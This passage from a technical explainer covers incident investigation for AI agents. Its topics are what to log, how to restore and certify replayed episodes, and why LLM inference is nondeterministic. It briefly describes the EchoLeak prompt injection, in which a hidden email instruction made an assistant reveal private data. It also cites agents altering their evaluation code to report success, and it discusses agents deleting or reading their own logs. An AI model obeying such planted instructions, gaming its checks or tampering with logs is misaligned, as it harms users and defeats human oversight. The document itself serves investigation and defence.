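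A language model that could search the full trace named the right component in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. When it had only the outputs, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Removing only the inputs lowered accuracy on the step more (to 19%) than removing only the descriptions of the system (to 23%). Chen and colleagues also examined the failures in Who&When, whose records mostly lack inputs, and concluded that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of them from the outputs alone.

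This is good evidence for recording inputs. It also suggests that some of the poor scores on earlier benchmarks were due to poor logs. But the judge still missed the step in 70% of cases when given the full trace. The main tests used GPT-4o as the judge, and a newer model might do better.

The researchers then let the judge rerun the system. The judge proposed up to three suspect steps, changed each one's input to steer the agent away from the supposed mistake, and watched the next three steps. This raised its accuracy at identifying the faulty step from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about six more traces out of 220. When the judge didn't know the correct answer to the task, the gain was only 1.5 percentage points.

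These small gains are little evidence of how well counterfactual replay would work for agent 7. Chen and colleagues stopped after three steps because chance and unrelated changes in the agent's plans add more variation over longer runs. Their edit also *added* guidance. If an agent avoids a mistake after someone steers it away, the mistake was avoidable at that step, but that doesn't show that anything the agent had read caused it.

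### What developers should retain

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what developers and the companies that deploy agents should keep for investigators. These records should include complete inputs and outputs for the model and the other parts of the system, such as filters and the code that assembles prompts. The logs should also contain reasoning, timestamps, and anonymized user and session identifiers. The developer should also be able to supply the exact model and system version, the temperature, the random seeds and a history of changes. Tool records should include errors and the tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

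Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. Public advisories described the attack but left out the information needed to determine how and why the assistant had complied. Ezell and colleagues say investigators would need the email as the system received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning.

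This list covers most of what replay needs, and the tool states would help restore the environment. But it concentrates on one agent and its tools, and has no separate entry for who wrote a file that several agents read, or for what the writer had read. An operator could follow the list for agent 7 and still be unable to trace the note back to agent 3.

Investigators often have much less to work with. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still at an early stage. As an example, it cites a 2024 study that used language models to infer possible causes from incident reports, which are usually far less detailed than a log.

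### Storage and privacy

OpenTelemetry gives storage cost as one reason for not recording text by default. That cost can grow quickly if the system saves every request in full. Suppose an episode has 40 steps, each of which adds 1,000 tokens to the context. The 40 requests then contain 820,000 tokens in total, because each request repeats the earlier context. If the system saves each message once and lists which messages each request contained, it stores only 40,000 tokens of text.

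Text records take up little storage in most investigations. The UK AI Security Institute's tests produced 6,390 transcripts, most of them between 100 and 800 messages long, and each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens. At four bytes per token ID, an attempt of that length would take up about 10 megabytes, and all the transcripts would fit in 64 gigabytes. Snapshots are much larger, but an operator can save space by storing only what has changed since the previous snapshot, and by taking snapshots only before an agent reads a shared input or runs a destructive command.

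Discarding the early part of long logs would be a poor way to save space, because in two of the three systems that Chen and colleagues studied, the decisive mistakes were concentrated in the early steps.

Privacy is a stronger reason for restraint, since prompts and tool results can contain names, passwords and confidential documents. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators more complete ones when a case merits it. Chen and colleagues filtered personal identifiers and local file paths out of the traces they released, and they also mention hashing sensitive fields. But redaction can make a log unusable for replay, because agent 7 no longer receives the original text if, for example, a file path has been removed. A hash can confirm that two copies of a text match, but the model can't recover the text from it. The operator therefore has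 to keep an unredacted copy under strict access controls, and may have to let investigators run the replay on its premises.

The other safeguard is to delete logs after a set time. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default retention period that developers can extend if an incident needs investigating, and longer periods for riskier uses. When they checked in May 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store none of their data. For a shared input, the extension has to cover more than the agents that misbehaved. The operator would need to preserve the logs of the three agents that kept their backups, and agent 3's log even if agent 3 never deleted anything.

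### Logs outside the agents' reach

An agent with permission to delete files can delete its own log without trying to hide anything. Agent 7, for example, is looking for space on a nearly full disk, and old log files are an obvious thing to clear. Agents can also interfere deliberately. Kirgis and colleagues cite cases in which agents modified the code that evaluated them so that it would report success.

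The log should therefore go to a separate machine, through an account that can add entries but not change or remove them, and the agents shouldn't have access to that account. ReVirt kept its log outside the virtual machine for the same reason. Chen and colleagues used a proxy, a program that sits between the agents and the model and copies every request and response. This requires no changes to the agents' code, and an agent can't leave a model call out of the log unless it has another way to reach the model. But the proxy can't observe everything the tools do. A script that agent 7 started could delete files without the proxy recording each deletion, so the machine running the tools needs its own log.

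Agents also shouldn't be able to *read* the log. If they can, the log becomes another shared input. Agent 7 might then have learned from it that other agents were clearing old backups, even if it had never opened the notes file.

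## Restoring the episode and checking the restoration

To restart agent 7 just before it opened the notes file, the investigator has to restore the text the model had received by then and the files and programs that its tools act on. The text is in the log. The investigator can load the files and programs from a snapshot saved at that moment, or rebuild them by prefix re-execution. This means starting from an older copy of the environment and rerunning agent 7's recorded commands in order, up to the fork point, without calling the model.

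### Loading a snapshot

Some snapshots contain only files, while others also contain the memory of running programs. Files alone are often not enough. If agent 7 had loaded a list of backups into a Python session before the fork point, restoring only the files would leave that session missing or out of date. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) argues that files and memory have to come from the same moment, because otherwise a program may rely on file contents that are no longer on the disk.

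DeltaBox saves only what has changed since the previous checkpoint. In its developers' tests on coding tasks, an average step changed about 12% of the program's memory and 0.005% of the files. Taking a checkpoint took about 11 milliseconds, while the agent was waiting for the model, and restoring one took 1.86 milliseconds on average. Restoring by copying the files back and re-executing the earlier commands took 14.2 seconds. For 200 continuations, restoring would take less than a second with DeltaBox and 47 minutes with the other method, although the model calls would probably take much longer than either. The greater benefit is that if checkpoints add almost no overhead, the operator can take one at every step and doesn't have to guess which input will later come under suspicion.

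A snapshot of a machine doesn't include anything outside that machine. *Belayer*'s guarantee doesn't cover remote services that the agent can write to, and Dong and colleagues point out that undoing a write to a remote database requires help from the service that runs the database. If agent 7's backups were in cloud storage, restoring its disk would not bring them back. The notes file may have the same problem, since a file that twelve agents share is probably not on agent 7's own disk. In that case, the investigator would have to put the logged version of the file on an isolated substitute server.

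Restored programs can also hold data that no longer works, such as an expired login credential. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) notes that common network protocols assume a single client, so several copies of a machine can't all continue the same connection. The investigator also has to set the clock back to the time of the episode.

Some restorations fail without an error message. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried to restore AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps and their databases, by copying saved database files back into place. The program kept using a copy in memory instead of the restored files. They noticed only because they compared a hash of the restored state with that of the original.

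### Running the recorded commands again

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used prefix re-execution to restart coding agents from many points in their failed runs. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software. For each run, they started a fresh container and executed the recorded commands in order. After every command, they compared the printed output, the set of changed files and the return code (a number that indicates whether a command succeeded) with the record. They set 26 rules in advance for ignoring values such as timestamps and temporary file paths. If anything else differed, they dropped the run instead of patching it. Of the 94 runs, 70 passed, and the others had printed values that vary between executions.

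*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) reports that 707 of 708 restorations were exact on the same benchmark with the same simple agent program. The two results differ less than they seem to, because Gonuguntla measured agreement on return codes. A command that prints a different random number each time would pass that check but fail the stricter one.

Shen and colleagues could replace a run that failed the check with a similar one, but an investigator can't replace agent 7. If its commands don't replay, the investigator has to find out why, use a snapshot instead, or make a weaker claim.

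Re-execution repeats every action, including those that should happen only once. If agent 7 had emailed a customer at step 2, running its commands again would send a second email. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that calls repeated after a restoration can duplicate irreversible effects unless the system returns the recorded results instead. *Repair or Resample?* describes a replay mode that does this and stops at the first call that doesn't match the record. Returning a recorded result doesn't change the disk, so a sensible replayer for agent 7 would run the commands that affect only the local disk and answer all calls to outside services from the log.

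Restoring an episode can also change file dates. If agent 7 copied a backup before the fork point, rerunning the command may give the copy today's date, and the agent may then judge it too new to delete. A check that ignores all timestamps would miss the changed date. *ControlScope* (2026) normalizes the clock fields of files before comparing them but preserves the modification times that matter to the task.

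Rerunning agent 7's commands will not recreate a shared notes file that agent 3 wrote, so the investigator must either rerun the other agents' writes in their original order or insert the saved text.

When no copy of the original environment survives, someone has to rebuild it from the log. *Trace2Eval* (2026) scores such reconstructions by how well their tool results agree with the original ones. The mean score was 0.92, and 119 of 132 environments scored at least 0.8. That may be good enough for testing coding agents in general, but for agent 7 it would depend on whether the results that disagreed included the list of backups.

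### Copies that agree with each other but not with the original

Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed that a faulty restoration can get a perfect score on the obvious test of restoring a snapshot several times and checking whether the copies behave alike. They used AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent fills in the hidden squares of a grid by querying tools, and made the tools fail at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. They took snapshots at 24 states, which covered six subject areas, two numbers of hidden squares, and points one third and two thirds of the way through the task.

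A fixed program that knew the right answers, rather than a model, continued from each state, trying each square up to ten times if a tool failed. Any difference between two continuations therefore had to come from the environment or the restoration.

The restored copies passed every check when the random failures were switched off. With the failures on, Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran each episode live from a known seed, then restored its snapshot into new processes started from the same seed. Every copy had the same hash as the snapshot. The table shows how many of the 24 states had continuations that differed.

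| Comparison | Tools fail 5% of the time | Tools fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Live run and a second full run from the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a state rebuilt by prefix re-execution | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a restored snapshot | 9 | 20 |
| Five restored snapshots with each other | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a restored snapshot that includes the random-stream position | 0 | 0 |

A stream of random numbers determined which tool calls failed, and the snapshot did not record the live run's position in it. Suppose the stream begins with success, success, failure, success, failure, and the live run has used the first three outcomes by the fork point. Its next call succeeds and the one after that fails. A restored copy starts the stream from the beginning, so its first two calls succeed and its third fails. All five copies start from the same wrong place, so they agree with each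 other. The hashes didn't reveal the error because they covered only the snapshot's contents.

Giving the restored copies the right seed barely helped. They differed from the live run in 38% of states at the lower failure rate and 83% at the higher one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculated that continuations with unrelated random numbers would differ in about 45% and 84% of states, respectively.

Prefix re-execution avoided the problem because repeating the commands draws the same random numbers. A snapshot of the whole process's memory should also avoid it if that process draws the numbers, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp's snapshot held only the environment's data. With either kind of snapshot, the restored copies need to be compared with a run that didn't start from it, such as the live run or a re-execution from the beginning, because agreement among the copies shows only that the restoration is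 repeatable.

The final grade was the same in every comparison because the program kept retrying until it succeeded, so checking only the outcome would have missed the fault.

The exact rates shouldn't be taken as typical, partly because the 24 states were not a random sample. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also first used a single shared seed, under which 18 and 24 states diverged, and added the five-copy comparison and the separate seeds for each state after seeing those results. Their explanation is still convincing, because restoring the missing position removed every difference. The experiment can't show whether such differences would change a model's decisions. They could change agent 7's decisions if, for example, the command that measures disk usage failed in the restored run but not in the original.

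### What has to match

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, examined how much the result depends on what the investigator compares. They re-executed the archived code, without a model, for all 71 failed runs in an archive of 147 AppWorld runs by a 2024 version of GPT-4o. In one condition they used the settings declared for the original runs, including the seed. In the other they also reset the random number generator to that seed before every interaction. They replayed each run twice in each condition, 284 attempts in all, and counted a match only if both attempts matched.

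| What had to match | Runs admitted under declared settings | Runs admitted with generator resets |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, databases and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Databases and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

The verdict is AppWorld's result for whether the task succeeded, along with the number of tests passed and failed. One run did not finish within the time limit, so its final state is unknown.

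Resetting the generator let 26 more runs meet the strictest standard. Most of them had failed for a trivial reason. Under the declared settings, 25 runs failed the check because the printed expiry times of login tokens (strings that prove a user has logged in) differed. When Liu and Lu executed the rest of the code in those runs, 24 of the 25 ended with the right databases and verdict. In the four runs that make up the remaining gap, the output and verdict matched, but the phone app's database contained different data.

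Matching output shows that the commands printed the same text as before. This test is demanding, but it can fail because of an irrelevant expiry time and, as those four runs show, pass when the underlying data has changed. Matching databases show that the agent's tools will find the same stored data, but not that the clock, login credentials or random stream are right. Matching verdicts show the least, because every run in the audit had failed its task and there are many ways to fail. For agent 7, the equivalent would be running its recorded delete command and finding the backups gone, which would happen on almost any disk that held them.

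Confirming that two restorations used the same list of commands is an even weaker check than the verdict. Pakhomov and Nijkamp criticize an earlier study of context summaries for relying on this check at 590 restored points, because identical commands can lead to different states.

The comparison also depends on when the databases are exported. AppWorld's grader changed which copy of some databases the export function read, so if Liu and Lu had exported them after the grader ran, the number of admitted runs would have fallen from 42 to 35 and from 68 to 58.

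A restoration that passes all three checks may still go wrong later. Liu and Lu took one run that had passed under both settings and gave the two restored versions a new command requesting a password-reset code. Both printed the same response but stored different codes, because their random number generators were at different positions. Aligning the positions removed the difference. Either code would have worked, so the difference matters mainly for a pathwise question.

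A second test on the same run found a more serious problem. The original agent had logged in repeatedly and kept getting the same token. The restoration with generator resets reproduced this, but the one with declared settings produced 20 different tokens. Liu and Lu then logged out in each version and tried to edit a playlist with the first token. The edit failed in the version with generator resets, because logging out had cancelled the token, but it worked in the other. They picked this run because it was instructive, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. But they are a particular risk for counterfactual replay, because without the note, agent 7 may well issue commands that it never issued in the original run, and a check based on the original commands doesn't cover those.

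### Issuing a replay certificate

In a replay certificate, the investigator should state what they compared, which reference run they used, and how often the replay matched it. The investigator could produce one for agent 7 as follows.

1. Before restoring anything, decide what has to match, which differences to ignore, and what rate of agreement is high enough.
2. Choose a fixed series of commands to run after the fork point, so that no model is involved. Agent 7's own recorded commands are a good start, because the log contains their results. The investigator can add commands that the edited arm might need, such as listing the date and size of every backup.
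3. Obtain a reference run that doesn't come from the snapshot. The original episode is one, as far as its log goes. For the added commands, the investigator can rebuild the state by prefix re-execution and run them there.
4. Restore the snapshot several times, run the commands in each copy, and compare the copies with the reference as well as with each other.
5. Alter a few copies on purpose, for example by changing the date of one backup, to confirm that the comparison notices. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's check caught all 45 alterations of this kind, although such a test can't reveal something that the snapshot left out altogether.
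6. Report the rate over all attempts, including those that crashed or timed out, and go ahead only if it meets the standard set in step 1.

Even when every restoration succeeds, the number of attempts limits how high a success rate the test can establish. If restorations succeed with probability r, the chance that all n of them succeed is rⁿ. The usual 95% lower bound is the value of r at which this chance is 2.5%. To certify restoration, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, ran five restored copies and one live continuation per state and required all six to end in the same final state with the same grade. The check passed in all 200 states tested on AgentCE-Bench, for a lower bound of 98%, and in all 20 tested on AppWorld, for a lower bound of only 83%. A lower bound of 95% requires 72 successes without a failure.

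Those states were separate from nearly all of the ones in the main experiment, so the certificates are evidence that the restoration method works, not that each state in that experiment was restored correctly. An operator could run the same check before any incident by taking snapshots in routine episodes, letting the original agents continue, and comparing restored copies with them. This comparison needs an original that is still running, so it can't be done for agent 7 once it has finished. The investigator should still check agent 7's own snapshot, since a method that works on 200 ordinary episodes may fail when the disk is nearly full.

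If both arms start from the same restored copy, they share any restoration error and can still be compared with each other, but the result may not apply to the original episode. Pakhomov and colleagues didn't restore the agent's Python session in AppWorld, so every continuation there started in a fresh one. They could still compare their conditions, but they had no uninterrupted run as a baseline. If agent 7's restored disk had twice as much free space as the original, the comparison might correctly measure the note's effect on an agent with plenty of room, but not on the agent that had less room and deleted the backups.

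For a pathwise question, the agreement must be exact under the same random draws, both those in the environment and those used to choose the model's tokens. The fixed commands test only the environment, so the investigator must also show that the model repeats its outputs. In Gonuguntla's experiment, the environments were restored almost perfectly and the temperature was 0, but unedited continuations by one model still departed from the original run more than 90% of the time, and those by another about half the time.

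For a distributional question, the certificate has to show that a named quantity, such as the deletion rate, differs by no more than a margin fixed in advance between continuations from the restored state and continuations from the reference. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, because a small experiment can miss a large difference. Agent 7's original run is only one continuation, so the investigator could compare continuations from the snapshot with continuations from a state rebuilt by prefix re-execution. If agent 7 deleted the backups in 80 of 100 runs from each, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 11 percentage points either way, too wide to show that the rates differ by less than 10 points. With 200 runs from each and the same deletion rate, it would be about 8 points either way. This comparison would also miss any error that both states share, such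 as the wrong date.

*Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) warns of a security problem: machines restored from one snapshot may share the state of their random number generators. If agent 7's tools sometimes fail at random, 100 copies restored this way could all draw the same sequence of failures, and the measured deletion rate would depend on that one sequence. The investigator should therefore check the restoration with the saved generator state, then give each continuation a different seed.

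## Why the same model call can return different text

Even if agent 7 is restored perfectly, it may behave differently because the model may answer the same request differently. Part of this variation comes from randomly drawing each token, which an operator can usually control with a seed or a temperature of 0. Most of the rest comes from rounding, which can slightly change the scores the model computes, whatever the settings.

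### The random draw

A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways of using these numbers to pick a token. A program can add up the probabilities of the tokens in its vocabulary, one by one, until the total exceeds a random number between 0 and 1. If "delete" comes first and has a probability of 60%, any random number below 0.6 selects it. The program can also add a random amount to every token's score and pick the token with the highest result.

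To choose a token, Hugging Face's software adds up probabilities, while vLLM, a widely used program for running models, adds random amounts to the scores. Both methods give each token the right probability, but they produce different text from the same seed. If the investigator moves agent 7 from one program to the other, the logged seed will no longer reproduce the original text.

*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5 is one of the models that don't let users set the temperature. In the study, GPT-5 wrote test cases for the same 43 software requirements three times. The success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases varied between runs for ten of the requirements.

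### Rounding and the order of addition

Language models compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. A common format is bfloat16, which takes up 16 bits and keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. The number 257 lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule rounds it to 256. The sum of 256, 1 and 1 therefore depends on the order of addition:

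- From left to right, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, and adding the other 1 gives 256 again.
- If the program adds the two 1s first, it gets 2, and 256 + 2 is 258.

This happens less often in formats that keep more digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders. The results differ in bfloat16 but agree in FP32, a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits. Chips often keep running totals in a more precise format and round only at the end, so real errors tend to be smaller than in the example with 256. But a model adds very many numbers to score one token, and errors in early sums carry over into later ones.

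Rounding can change what an agent does. Suppose agent 7 runs at temperature 0 and its next word will be either "list", which has a score of 17, or "delete", whose score is 256 + 1 + 1 − 240. If the hardware rounds 257 to 256, adding from left to right gives 16, so the agent lists the backups. Adding the two 1s first gives 18, so it deletes them.

Yuan and colleagues report a case in which a model answered the same question twice at temperature 0 under different hardware settings. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it wrote "know". In the other, both were at about 46.6%, with "have" very slightly ahead. The difference may have been a single rounding step. A ratio of 49.75 to 43.91 corresponds to a gap of 0.125 between the two words' logits, which is the spacing between adjacent bfloat16 numbers from 16 to 32.

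At higher temperatures, the chosen token can change without a tie. If the random number is 0.600 and the probability of "delete" shifts from 0.601 to 0.599, the program picks a different token even though the seed is the same. The size of the shift depends on how close the probability is to 0 or 1. With two candidate tokens, a small change *d* in the gap between their scores changes a probability *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)*d*. A change of 0.125 moves a probability of 0.5 to about 0.53, but one of 0.99 to only 0.991. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the same pattern on several models and GPUs, the chips that run most language models. The effect was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

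### How other users' requests change the result

Because of rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. The order can change between identical requests because the load on the server changes, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025).

1. The number of requests that reach a server varies from moment to moment.
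2. The server processes requests in groups, called batches, to make better use of the GPU. The load therefore determines the batch size.
3. The small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, called kernels, divide the work differently for different batch sizes. With a large batch, there is enough work for each of the GPU's cores to handle whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum between several cores and combines the parts afterwards.
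4. Splitting a sum changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding and sometimes the token.

Agent 7's model call might include the sum 256 + 1 + 1. At a busy time, one core might add the numbers from left to right and get 256 after rounding. At a quiet time, one core might hold the 256 while another adds the two 1s, giving a total of 258. If the nearly full disk set off alerts on a busy afternoon and the investigator reruns the episode at night, the same request may get a different answer.

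The result for one request can depend on the other requests in its batch, although mathematically it should not. Horace He demonstrated this with a matrix multiplication, the most common operation in a language model. Computing one row of the result alone and computing it as part of a batch of 2,048 rows gave answers that differed by up to 1,669, in a sum whose running totals can reach about a billion. Ordinary kernels lack batch invariance, the property that the result for one request never depends on the rest of the batch.

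The older explanation blamed a race between the GPU's cores. If every core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on which core happens to finish first. Thinking Machines Lab quotes a version of this account that also appears in Yuan and colleagues' paper. It rejects the account for two reasons:

- Multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gives exactly the same result every time, although many cores work at once.
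- The computation that produces a token's scores usually contains no operation in which cores race to update a total. Either one core does the whole sum, or the kernel combines the parts in a fixed order.

The older account does apply to some GPU operations that race, including one common in training. This also doesn't undermine Yuan and colleagues' measurements, since they deliberately varied the batch size and the hardware.

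If the new account is right, the server would repeat its answer to agent 7 given exactly the same set of requests. In record-and-replay terms, the makeup of the batch is a nondeterministic event that nobody logged. Agent 7's operator usually can't log it, because the other requests come from the provider's other customers.

### One thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines Lab sent the open-weight model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The lab got 80 distinct answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

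All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Most of the 80 versions must therefore have diverged later, among those 992.

When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, which run more slowly, all 1,000 answers were the same. This is strong evidence that batch effects caused the earlier variation, although the test covered only one prompt and one model.

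For an investigator, how often two answers match matters more than how many distinct answers there were. No answer appeared more than 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. A replay certificate that required identical text would therefore fail in more than nine out of ten comparisons, even with the request restored perfectly and the temperature at 0.

### Other sources of variation

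LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also calls varying batch sizes the largest source of nondeterminism, but cites He's post for this. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) report separate measurements in *Vosti*. They ran two small models on one GPU with the default settings of vLLM and SGLang, another program for serving models. They changed one aspect of the computation at a time and checked whether the model's scores for the next token still matched to the last bit. The table shows the number of exact matches out of the total comparisons.

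| Software and model | Batch | Prompt in pieces | Reading or writing | Cached beginning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, Llama 3.1 8B | 177 of 296 | 49 of 90 | 53 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| SGLang, Llama 3.1 8B | 156 of 296 | 50 of 90 | 59 of 384 | 4 of 14 |
| vLLM, Gemma 3 4B | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| SGLang, Gemma 3 4B | 81 of 296 | 42 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 2 of 14 |

This test is very strict, since a single different bit in any token's score counts as a mismatch. Most such differences wouldn't change the chosen token. The test still shows that the batch is only one of several things that can alter the scores.

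"Prompt in pieces" refers to chunked prefill. Prefill is the stage in which the model reads the prompt. A server may split a long prompt into chunks so it can work on other requests in between, and the chunk size can depend on load.

"Reading or writing" compares two ways of processing the same tokens. A model reads a prompt many tokens at a time but normally writes one token at a time, and the kernels divide the work differently in the two cases. This affects every replay that starts mid-episode. The server originally processed agent 7's tokens one by one as the model wrote them, but in the replay it reads them together as part of the prompt.

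Caching the beginning of the context is also a particular concern for agents. Servers keep intermediate results for text they have already processed, so that they don't have to process an agent's whole context again at every step. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens. If 80 tokens are cached and 48 are new, a kernel that handles them separately needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If it processes all 128 together, it needs only four blocks, so it groups the additions differently. The server probably had most of agent 7's earlier context in its cache during the original episode, but a replay three weeks later would have to start without it.

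#### Expert routing

Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a small part of the network, the router, sends each token to a few of many specialized parts called experts. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, point out that the choice of experts can depend on the other requests in the batch, because each expert may have limited capacity. If other users' tokens have filled an expert, agent 7's token may go to a different one. The model then performs a different calculation, not just the same one with different rounding. Rounding can also change which expert the router chooses when two are nearly tied.

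#### Several GPUs and different hardware

Models too large for one GPU often use tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's calculations among several GPUs and then combines the results. Changing the number of GPUs changes the partial sums. Different types of GPU also use different kernels and may carry out the same instruction in a different order.

Karvonen and colleagues measured how often such changes alter the chosen token. They generated text on one set-up, then gave the same text to a reference set-up and checked whether it would pick the same token at each position with the same seed. The reference set-up received the original text before each position, so one mismatch couldn't cause others. For two models without experts, 99% of tokens matched regardless of the GPU type, the number of GPUs or the serving software.

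For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, almost all tokens matched when both set-ups were the same. The match rate fell to 98% with four GPUs instead of one, 97% with an older type of GPU and 95% with different serving software. Expert routing may explain why this model was more sensitive, although the experiment didn't isolate its effect. Even with the wrong seed, between 76% and 85% of tokens matched, because at most positions one token is much more likely than the others.

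#### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small, fast model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them together and accepts or replaces them. The standard version leaves the probability of each possible text unchanged. But it uses random numbers to decide whether to accept a proposal, so the text that a given seed produces also depends on what the small model proposed. Qin and colleagues note that a slightly different score can change whether the large model accepts a token. This matters little for questions about the distribution of outputs, but it can prevent someone from reproducing a particular run.

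#### Changes behind the same model name

A provider can alter its system without renaming the model, and may not know it has done so. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and kept the program from picking the most likely tokens. Some English prompts got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

Different hosts of the same open-weight model can also return different text. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues compared their own copy of Llama 3.1 8B with five companies' versions at temperature 0. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit original. SiliconFlow's resembled those of a version compressed to eight bits, which is what the company advertised. Cerebras's and DeepInfra's answers differed more, probably in large part because these companies inserted an older system prompt. Their models therefore received different text from what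 the user thought they had sent.

These changes are more dangerous for counterfactual replay than rounding. Rounding mostly adds noise to both arms, while a changed model or system prompt can shift the deletion rate. If the change happens between running the unedited arm and running the edited arm, it could look like an effect of the note.

### How much outputs vary

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) gave multiple-choice questions to five models, ten times each, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. On some tasks, a model's accuracy varied by up to 15 percentage points between runs. Longer outputs were less stable. The cause was not yet settled, but they suspected the techniques that providers use to serve many requests quickly, because a small model run on their own GPUs without those techniques repeated its answers exactly.

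The models are out of date, but their results still show that the text can vary more than the answer. When GPT-4o had to decide whether a series of directions led back to the starting point, all ten runs produced the same text for 46% of the questions and the same answer for 99.6%. On college mathematics, the text never matched in all ten runs, and the answer matched for only half of the questions. Agent 7 might word its reasoning differently in every rerun and still delete the backups each time, or its decision might be so close that a change of wording alters it.

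Yuan and colleagues tested four models with up to eight billion parameters at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes long chains of reasoning before it answers. On 500 mathematics problems, its text differed between set-ups for more than 90% of the problems in bfloat16, but for only 2.2% in FP32. Its accuracy in bfloat16 had a standard deviation of 1 percentage point across the set-ups, so most of the differences in text either didn't change whether the answer was right or cancelled each other out in the overall score.

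On a set of 30 competition problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. Each problem counts for 3.3 points in such a small set, but 9 points is still a lot of variation for a setting that many people consider deterministic. The length of the model's answers also varied greatly.

When Yuan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and averaged four runs per problem on the larger set, the standard deviation between set-ups was at most 0.6 points for any of the four models. This is reassuring for the distributional question, because a deletion rate is also an average over many runs. Rounding doesn't prevent a reliable average, but Yuan and colleagues warn that it can increase the number of runs needed.

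To find where answers split, Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed and arranged the responses as a tree, in which responses with the same beginning share a branch. About 95% of the points in the tree had only one next token, about 5% had two, and 0.2% had more. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B on their own server, 99.8% of the points had only one next token.

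These percentages don't measure how often each token flips. A split counts the same whether 500 responses take the less common branch or only one does, and once a response has a branch to itself, that branch can't split again. The two tests also used different models. Still, the results fit the idea that variation is concentrated at a few uncertain choices and that varying server load adds to it.

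Reruns on a private server with little other traffic can make an outcome look more certain than it was. If an investigator reruns agent 7 there 100 times at temperature 0, the agent may produce exactly the same text and delete the backups every time. Those 100 runs would only repeat a single result, and the original run, on a busy server, might have gone differently.

### How small differences add up

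Even rare flips can make it nearly impossible for a long episode to repeat exactly. If each token has an independent probability *q* of differing from the original, a text of *n* tokens diverges with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. At an illustrative rate of one flip per 5,000 tokens, a 1,000-token answer would diverge 18% of the time, a 5,000-token answer 63% of the time, and a 50,000-token episode more than 99.99% of the time.

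Real flips are spread less evenly than in the illustration. A long file path that the agent copies from a tool result may contain almost no uncertain tokens, while the first words of a new plan may contain several. Flips can also be much more frequent. If 99% of tokens match, as in Karvonen and colleagues' tests of the two models without experts, a 500-token answer has less than a 1% chance of matching throughout.

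After the first flip, the model's later tokens depend on different text, so the two runs don't usually return to the same words. A flip from "check" to "inspect" may have no effect on the next command, but other flips can change what the agent learns. If a flip leads agent 7 to list the backups by size instead of by date, the tool returns a different list, and the agent may notice a different backup first.

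The distance from the fork point to the deletion therefore matters a lot for a pathwise question. At one flip per 5,000 tokens, an unedited rerun has a 94% chance of matching the original word for word after 300 tokens. If agent 7 deletes the backups within 300 tokens of reading the note, most reruns would reproduce the deletion exactly. If it first spends 50,000 tokens examining the disk, almost none would reproduce it exactly, even if the agent still deletes the backups.

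## Making model calls repeatable and what it costs

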